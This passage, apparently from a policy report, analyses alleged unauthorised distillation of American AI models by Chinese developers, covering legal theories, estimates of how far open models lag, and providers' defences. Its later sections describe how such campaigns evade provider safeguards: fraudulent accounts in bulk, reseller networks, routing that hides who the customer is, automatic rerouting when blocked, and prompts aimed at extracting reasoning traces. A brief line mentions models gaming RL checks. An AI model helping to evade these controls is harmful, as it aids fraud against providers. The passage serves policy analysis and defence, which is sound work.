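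The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they base on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't establish this. Billions of tokens is a lot for post-training, about as much as DeepSeek used for its R1 students, but very little compared with the text used in pre-training.

### The dates in the advisory

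The section on DeepSeek has a more basic problem. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
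| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these could have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The last three also fall outside the agencies' period, unless "mid-2025" extends to the end of September.

The list makes more sense if "R1" and "V3" include later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, and FDD notes that some developers soon claimed the update had learned from Gemini. Claude 3.7 or a Gemini 2.5 preview could have contributed to it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came too late for that update, but they could have contributed to later versions of V3, which reached V3.2 at the end of the year. So the agencies may have good evidence about the later versions but have described it carelessly.

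On this reading, however, the advisory provides hardly any evidence about the R1 that caused alarm in January 2025. Of the models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time, but neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate for R1's teacher, isn't on the list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But that figure comes from the original V3 paper, so data from models released in 2025 can't have affected it.

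Moonshot's list of teacher models includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model with open weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot had no access rules to evade to use it.

### What Chinese documents show

Chinese developers' papers are better evidence of training than American traffic records because the researchers describe what they did with the outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne carried its findings on 17 November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

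The clearest example is a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini to produce 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

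Alibaba's own researchers described something similar in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. In a third case, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate programming agents.

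The Alibaba paper may be the most useful public evidence on the subject, because in it one of the six accused companies had described training its models on OpenAI's outputs. It doesn't confirm the advisory's claims about Alibaba, which concern other teacher models and a later date, or show that Alibaba's best models depended on this data. The teacher models in these papers were well behind the frontier by 2026, and some of the projects were small.

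The practice has also spread well beyond the AI companies. Reuters found Chinese businesses building software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the data. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't tell companies to distill American models.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, August 2026) carried an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents with military connections. In one case, a People's Liberation Army intelligence unit wanted help with sensitive source code but couldn't let an outside model handle classified material. It used GPT-3.5 to write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Some of the other cases are ordinary distillation with no obvious American connection, such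 as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so counting papers that mention distillation would overstate the reliance on American models.

### Chinese replies

China's government has mostly defended distillation. Chen and Li (2026) reported the commerce ministry's response to the advisory in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a common and essentially neutral way for models to learn from one another, which American companies use too. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

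Nobody disputes that distillation is common. The ministry's general defence doesn't address the American complaint, which is about false accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breach of terms.

In July China's commerce ministry made the opposite accusation, claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, a charge reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites the American company Cursor as an example. Cursor promoted its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and admitted this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses. But Cursor built on weights that Moonshot had released for others to use, which is different from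 collecting outputs through false accounts. Fudan's other comparison, with Stanford's Alpaca, is closer because Alpaca's developers trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments, but according to an American official, it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft.

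Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China also insisted its AI industry had progressed independently. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News International. Alibaba did not respond about the November document review.

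DeepSeek addressed the earlier suspicions in a later version of its R1 paper. It wrote that V3-Base's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI. It also said that the reasoning examples used in R1's post-training came from its own R1-Zero. If this account is true, which nobody outside the company has been able to check, R1 learned from OpenAI's models only by accident, as any model trained on the recent web would.

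### The legal position

No statute in the US or China specifically forbids distillation, and Fudan University notes that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property. American law offers the providers only older rules that fit distillation imperfectly.

The providers' simplest claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a Chinese company bought access from a reseller, the provider would have to show that the company itself had accepted the terms, and then enforce a judgment in China. Someone who trains on ChatGPT conversations that other people posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did, may never have agreed to the terms. Anthropic had announced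 no lawsuits when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) appeared, the day after the company made its accusations.

A copyright claim is probably weaker still. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture, so text that Claude writes in response to a short prompt is unlikely to qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an output to the customer. A provider that sued over training would also have to overcome the fair use defence that AI companies themselves rely on. In June 2025 a California court ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, though Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. For this reason, many people found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic's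 complaint about distillation.

Trade-secret law looks more promising, but courts would have to extend it. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs are trade secrets at all. An answer sold to any paying customer isn't secret, but Toner suggests that distillation might let a developer recreate a competitor's training data, which is. Reasoning traces that a provider deliberately hides might also qualify. American law also generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, though a provider could argue that lying to open an account is an improper way to obtain the product.

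The same article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly because the accounts were fraudulent. Under that theory, the offence would be the unauthorised access itself, whatever the developer did with the answers. Prosecutors would still have trouble bringing defendants in China to court.

In 2025 a witness from the Center for Strategic and International Studies urged Congress to make intentional distillation in breach of a provider's terms a crime, and in April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The executive branch can already impose penalties without a new law or court ruling on whether distillation is theft. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, if specific facts give "reasonable cause to believe" that its activities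 threaten national security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets that standard.

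## How much distillation explains the closeness of open models to the frontier

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was about three months behind the closed models that anyone could pay to use. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, one of the six companies that the US agencies accuse of unauthorised distillation. The gap was wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry estimated that it was six to seven months in October.

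These are short lags for companies with far fewer chips than their American rivals. Distillation is a popular explanation, but well-informed people disagree about how much it explains.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates compare an open-weight model with earlier closed models. Raschka, for example, takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale maintained by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, to 93 days by 3 December, because no better open-weight model came out. By then the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

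Epoch AI uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, and predicts the model's score like this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known results.

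Other groups have used different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on benchmarks with public questions to results on benchmarks with private ones.

| Source | What the models were compared on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
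| Raschka | Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity version of the ECI, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, with or without a teacher model, so some of the apparent closeness of open models to the frontier may not carry over to private benchmarks or new problems.

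The choice of index can also change the answer a lot. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The cybersecurity estimate rests on even less data. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

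Forecasts of when open models will catch up have been inaccurate. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* reached that date by extrapolating a shrinking gap, but Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days on it. A July forecast by scaling01 was too late instead. It estimated from national trends that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, in March 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro had apparently passed that level by November, since it matched the newer and stronger Claude Fable 5.1.

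All these figures compare released models. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so the real gap between developers is probably larger. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

### What needs explaining

A lag of a few months is not unusual in itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure when it came out in July 2024, closer than DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) or Kimi K3 (95 days). Its release predates the period covered by the agencies' accusations, and Meta had plenty of chips. The puzzle is how Chinese companies stay this close with much less computing power.

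Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with $6.6\times10^{25}$, about eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is twice the true value, Moonshot got a similar score with less than a fifth of the compute.

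If distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, as Epoch AI guesses, it would account for a good part of that difference. But Moonshot also had almost six months of other people's progress to draw on, including published research and newer open models. scaling01 points out that following is generally easier than leading, because followers can see which directions work at the frontier. Chinese companies may also concentrate their RL on the skills that popular indexes measure.

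scaling01 looked for distillation in the rate of progress itself. Since some time between August and October 2025, the fastest Chinese developers had improved more quickly than American ones on the Intelligence Index, despite having less computing power. That might mark the start of large-scale distillation. It might equally come from picking the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, or from a lucky run of releases, and scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate. On the ECI, the average lag was three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate and four months in the more recent one, so that index gives no sign that the alleged campaigns brought open models closer.

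### The case that it is essential

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate by how much. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviews Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. Those papers are good evidence that researchers distil and particularly want reasoning traces, but they can't show how a company's best model would have scored without those traces.

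Well-funded, technically skilled firms in a very competitive market have put a lot of effort into evading American defences against distillation. CNAS thinks it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the effort weren't helping them.

The companies presumably gain something, but their persistence is evidence of a large gain only to the extent that the effort was costly. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the expected cost as trivial relative to the value of the capabilities, which IAPS takes to be high. If the cost really is trivial, a company would continue even for a modest gain, so its persistence doesn't reveal much about the size of the gain.

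CNAS also cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. Its more substantial point is that Chinese developers may depend on American models for training data. American developers buy training examples from companies that hire experts to write them, but China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped.

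Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, supports this based on visits to most of the leading Chinese developers. One team had tried local data vendors and found their data too poor to be worth the money. But the blog describes the shortage as easy to fix, because preparing data is a low-margin business that anyone can enter. It predicts that if American companies shut off distillation completely, the companies that rely on it most would be set back temporarily.

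### The case that RL matters more

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because developers mostly use distilled data in SFT, which supplied a larger share of a model's gains before companies scaled up RL. Lambert believes that Chinese developers do train on Claude's outputs, and thinks this is why some of their models identify themselves as Claude. The outputs are most useful when a developer enters a new field where American companies are far ahead, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark. The developer can then use a frontier model's answers for a first round of SFT, but still has to generate and filter more data, and do extensive RL, to come close to Kimi K3.

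Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further in a blog post, doubting that losing access to American models would greatly hamper Chinese developers. Distilled traces mostly give a model a starting point for RL. A developer without a teacher model can instead train repeatedly on its own model's correct answers, which takes more computation but works. In Millidge's experience, the harder problems in RL are building varied environments, preventing models from gaming the checks, and coping with unreliable checks, and a rival's answers don't solve any of these problems.

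R1-Zero is good evidence for this view because it learned to reason without a teacher's traces. But it had 671 billion parameters, and the smaller models tested by DeepSeek and by Raoof et al. did far better with a teacher's traces than with RL alone. Starting data seems to matter more than Millidge allows, at least for small models and agent tasks.

The data doesn't have to come from an American company. Raoof and colleagues got their best results with Chinese open-weight teachers, and DeepSeek says it made R1's starting data with R1-Zero. Millidge adds that American companies also learn from outside experts, whom they pay to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could do the same. They use models instead because that is cheaper and easier.

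Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the two sides address different questions. The agencies' claim is about how much distilled data contributed to existing models, while Millidge asks how much worse future models would be if developers had to replace it. Distillation could account for much of a model's post-training and still be fairly easy to replace. A government deciding whether to restrict access needs to know how hard replacement would be. It would be harder for a country short of computing power than for most, because making its own traces uses chips.

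### Counting the tokens

The volume of data is the only part of the dispute that has been quantified. Interconnects estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS compares that with the data DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. On those figures, the three companies collected between 23 and 63 times as much. DeepSeek's own averages imply that the R1 dataset was about 4.3 billion tokens, which would make the ratio larger.

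CNAS says that even a third of the total would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude, and the companies' shares were nowhere near equal:

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each | Multiple of R1's SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
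| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |

DeepSeek's exchanges would not have filled one R1-sized dataset. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that the exchanges came from a small team. The amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to matter. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be reasonable.

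The number of tokens per exchange is an assumption, however, and probably a high one. DeepSeek's examples for R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, including complete reasoning traces. At that length, 16 million exchanges would come to less than 90 billion tokens. A request to grade an answer may produce only a few useful tokens, and developers discard much of what they collect. Lambert says most distillation uses many tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text.

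However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) reports a later accusation against Alibaba involving 28.8 million exchanges, more than the other three companies' combined total. By Lambert's method, that would be another 290 to 720 billion tokens.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to results. The four Chinese developers whose progress scaling01 tracked in July include DeepSeek, which made the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's first report, but not MiniMax, which made by far the most.

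### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, and Lambert concludes from the timing that distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that thirty-seven days is enough to collect data, and Moonshot could have added a late round of SFT. But it would have had little time to filter the data, test whether it helped and run RL afterwards. New data from a stronger teacher also sometimes makes a model worse, as the Olmo 3 team found. So Moonshot may have taken the data and used some of it, as the agencies say, and the data may have made little difference, as Lambert says.

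The agencies don't seem to mean a later version of K3, because the White House made the same accusation in July, when only the original existed.

Distilling Fable 5 isn't needed to explain K3's scores either. K3 was about as capable as the American models of February and March 2026, by scaling01's ECI estimate. It scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If Moonshot did rely heavily on American models as teachers, older ones are more plausible. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, among the models Moonshot distilled.

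Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a better candidate for having learned from Fable 5, because Moonshot had almost five months to do so before publishing the weights. But in Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro ranks above Fable 5 and level with Fable 5.1. A student model trained only to copy text normally ends up weaker than its teacher, so Moonshot either learned very quickly from Fable 5.1, which was nine weeks old, or gained a good deal from its own RL and other training. The second explanation seems more likely.

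### A company that abstained and a model that was late

ByteDance offers something like a natural experiment. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023, years before any threat of American sanctions, and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan writes that several smaller Chinese companies accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance, although it is one of China's largest technology companies.

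This is some of the better evidence that distillation matters. Interconnected argued that developers inside large technology companies need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses. If so, avoiding it should have hurt ByteDance less than most developers. The later accusation against Alibaba also suggests that a large company can find distillation worthwhile.

But ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways, including its products, staff and research priorities. The only source for the ban is a press report, and outsiders can't tell how strictly researchers followed it. The ban apparently covered all competitors' models, presumably including open-weight Chinese ones. A company that lost access only to American APIs could still learn from the Chinese models, so ByteDance's experience would tend to overstate how much losing those APIs would hold a company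 back.

The delay of Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is more direct evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had planned to release the model, with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

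If the account is accurate, losing some access to American models has slowed at least one Chinese company, which suggests that distillation makes a real difference. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has said how much of the delay the safeguards caused. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain why the model was already behind schedule for most of the month. The rule does seem to be the larger threat, though. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said that losing overseas computing power entirely could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size of GLM-5.5.

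### The experiment that would settle it

CNAS says the direct test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. To measure how much a restriction would weaken the model, the experiment would also need a third version, in which the developer used the same money and chips to replace the missing data with traces from its own model or an open-weight teacher.

Outsiders lack nearly everything they would need to measure how much distillation contributed. CNAS lists the missing items as the developer's baseline model, its private training data and the distilled outputs, which are scattered across several American companies' systems. Repeating the full training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI projects that such runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. The result might also be out of date by the time it was ready, because developers find new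 uses for a teacher model.

Analysts also cannot determine how much distillation contributed by examining the finished models. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern, because technical skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to focus scarce resources on skills that customers pay for.

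The Chinese companies could run a cheaper version of the experiment by repeating only the post-training, and they may well have done so, but they have little reason to publish the result. An American provider could also approximate the experiment. DeepSeek has published the base model from which it made R1, and a provider that kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts could fine-tune that model on them. The provider would still have to guess the rest of the recipe, including the RL that followed.

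## Controlling who can query a frontier model

A provider can refuse customers when they open an account or pay, or cut them off while they are using the model. American companies do all of this, but they report that Chinese developers still collected millions of answers. Part of the problem is that many requests reach the model through another company, which may know who the customer is when the provider doesn't.

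### From sign-up to suspension

Providers first check where the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic serve only the countries on their lists, and China isn't on either. A location rule doesn't cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in places it doesn't serve. The ownership rule is harder to enforce because an email address and a credit card reveal little about who owns a business.

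Providers also check identity. OpenAI requires some API customers to submit a government-issued ID before they can use certain advanced models. This makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, but someone other than the verified person may be using the account. Providers can also check whether supposedly unrelated customers use the same payment methods, as Anthropic found with the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek.

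Once an account is open, the provider can monitor how the customer uses it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their type, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The agencies say Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, which would produce these patterns. Providers also run classifiers, programs that pick out suspicious prompts, such as attempts to extract a full reasoning trace. If a provider becomes suspicious, it can ban the account or give it answers that are less useful for training.

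Toner told the Senate that many of the possible measures would probably flag legitimate activity and interfere with normal commercial use. Because fraudulent accounts are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest accounts would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones.

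Academic researchers may be especially exposed, since their experiments can involve thousands of similar prompts. Toner notes that they commonly distil from companies' models, and that people largely accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial rival.

A provider can better detect distillation by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. Few honest customers share a payment method, a prompt template and a daily schedule with hundreds of other customers. But the provider needs information about all the accounts involved to see such a pattern, and it often doesn't have it.

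### What each company can see

CNAS distinguishes four kinds of signal that can separate unauthorised distillation from ordinary use:

- **Prompt:** what the customer asks for and what the model answers.
- **Identity:** who is asking, judging by the account details, the age of the account, the payment method and the API key (the password-like code that accompanies each request).
- **Network:** where the request comes from, and whether that fits the address on the account.
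- **Behaviour:** how the customer acts over time, including the volume of requests, templates that recur across many accounts, and sudden switches to a newly released model.

Which of these a company sees depends on the route the request takes:

| Route | What the company running the model sees | Who may know the real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | All four signals, but only for its own service | The developer |
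| Cloud provider | All four signals, though the model's developer may see little or nothing | The cloud provider |
| Routing service | The prompts, often with the routing service's identity and network address in place of the customer's | The routing service |
| Reseller | The prompts, with a false identity and origin, mixed in with other customers' requests | The reseller, in some cases |

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has a strong incentive to act against suspicious accounts, because it loses more from a rival's progress than it earns from those accounts. But it sees only the traffic on its own service. If someone queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS), each company sees only part of the traffic.

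When a customer uses Claude through AWS, the request goes to Amazon rather than Anthropic. Amazon promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the model's developer, and many businesses choose a cloud provider partly for this privacy. So Anthropic may be unable to check those requests for distillation. The cloud provider could check them, but CNAS points out that it has less reason to, since its business doesn't depend on any one developer staying ahead. The big cloud companies also sell access to open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Contracts don't always make clear whether the cloud provider or the developer is responsible for stopping a distillation campaign.

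Routing services such as OpenRouter give software developers one connection to models from many companies. They have many legitimate uses, such as finding the cheapest model for a task and switching to another when a provider has an outage. They can also send requests under their own credentials, so that a Chinese customer's prompts look like any other OpenRouter traffic. The routing service has records that would identify the customer, but it has no obligation to share them, and it earns money by handling as many requests as possible. OpenRouter has a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers choose whether to turn it on, so it is mainly useful to those who already want to follow the rules.

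### The reseller market

Reseller networks, which people in China call transfer stations, sell access to American models that customers there can't buy directly. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from CNAS and the sources it cites. Anyone can find sellers on ordinary Chinese shopping sites, and the most popular reseller of Claude's API has made over 50,000 sales. CNAS scanned the internet for the open-source software that many resellers use and found it unusually concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore.

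The customers include programmers, researchers and other people who want help with coding, translation or drafting. Some are apparently large companies. One operator, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and advertises itself as Asia's largest enterprise platform of its kind. These are CloseAI's own claims, and they don't show what the clients used the models for.

Less information is public about prices, and CNAS lists pricing among the things investigators could still document. Bulk purchases of subscriptions, which the US agencies describe, would let a reseller undercut the official API price, because a subscription costs the same however much of its allowance the customer uses. CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so it evidently expects to lose accounts and sets its prices to cover the losses.

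A developer can make distillation harder to spot by going through a reseller. The developer's requests are mixed with those of ordinary customers, and the combined traffic looks much like normal use. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation hidden among unrelated requests. The provider still sees every prompt, because its model has to process it, but may be unable to tell which prompts belong to the same campaign.

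Law enforcement has had limited success. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud as well as unauthorised computer access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for its Azure OpenAI models. Customers had used the models to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Such operators can often reopen under another company name, and some are in places where the authorities don't pursue them.

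A developer might also buy other people's conversations with the model instead of querying it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection. Some resellers can see the requests and answers they pass along, so they could in principle keep copies and sell them. The provider would then see only real customers asking real questions. Checks on who is asking would not prevent this unless they drove the reseller out of business.

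### What bans accomplish

Bans have not stopped unauthorised distillation. When a provider closes an account, the network replaces it, and CNAS says operators dissolve and re-form faster than providers can act against individual accounts. Developers also adapt their methods to new defences. The US agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and others that test the quality of the answers to check whether the provider has tampered with them.

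A ban does make each answer more expensive, however. If an answer costs $c$, a replacement account costs $a$, and the account lasts for $n$ exchanges, the cost per exchange is

$$c + \frac{a}{n}$$

Anthropic's figures for the first three companies it accused work out to about 670 exchanges per account. If each account costs $20 to replace, replacements add about 3 cents to each exchange, or about $480,000 for all 16 million. If Anthropic could cut the average to 50 exchanges per account, replacements would add 40 cents to each exchange, or $6.4 million in total. A well-funded company could afford that, but it would need 320,000 accounts instead of 24,000, and it might have more trouble finding that many plausible identities than paying for the accounts.

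Bans may disrupt the collection of agent sessions more, because these can take many exchanges and a session that breaks off halfway is less useful as a training example. The Business Times attributed the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly to better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that such defences can have a substantial combined effect. It isn't clear how much of that effect came from bans and how much from changes to the answers.

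### Sharing signals between competitors

Each company sees only part of a distillation campaign, so the obvious remedy is to combine what they know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has begun to let its members share information about distillation. CNAS considers the Forum a plausible basis for a larger effort but wants it to admit more companies. Neither xAI nor the routing service OpenRouter was a member when CNAS published its paper in June 2026. CNAS would like to include OpenRouter in the information sharing. Developers have some leverage over routing services because these services depend on access to American models.

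CNAS suggests copying a system that technology companies use against terrorist material. A member computes a hash, a short code derived from a file, and puts it in a shared database. Other members can then recognise the same file without anyone sharing the file itself. To detect distillation, AI companies would share hashes of suspicious prompts, and a match between two companies would suggest a common campaign.

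This will probably be harder with prompts than with terrorist videos, which people often repost unchanged. An ordinary hash changes completely if the text changes by one word, and the campaigns Anthropic described used tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, so the companies would need hashes that stay similar when the text does. Such hashes are more likely to match an innocent customer's prompt, and they may also reveal more about what the prompt contained.

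Two areas of American law also make companies cautious. The first is antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, since the information is technical and doesn't cover matters such as prices. Congress added an explicit exemption the next year. But those rules were written for malware and break-ins, while distillation misuses a service that the provider sells. CNAS wants the two agencies to confirm that the same reasoning applies to distillation.

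Privacy law is the other difficulty. The Stored Communications Act limits what a provider can disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but whether this allows sharing across an industry is unsettled. CNAS proposes guidance covering account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, and excluding personal information about legitimate users. Guidance could only clarify the existing exception, though, and widening it would require Congress to act.

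Several people have tried to change the antitrust rules. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a proposed bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

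When AI companies made a much broader request, for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, the Trump administration accused them of protecting themselves from competition, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It may not oppose sharing signals of distillation, though, since in September its own security agencies urged companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and routing services. The agencies presented this as something companies still needed to set up, which suggests that existing arrangements were fairly limited.

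Toner also favours sharing threat intelligence, because it helps against other kinds of misuse too. She warns that a narrow focus on distillation could backfire if it made American companies less competitive or drew resources from other threats. For example, hackers had recently stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers, and much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. A company that spent its security budget on finding suspicious API accounts could lose more through a theft like that.

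### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress
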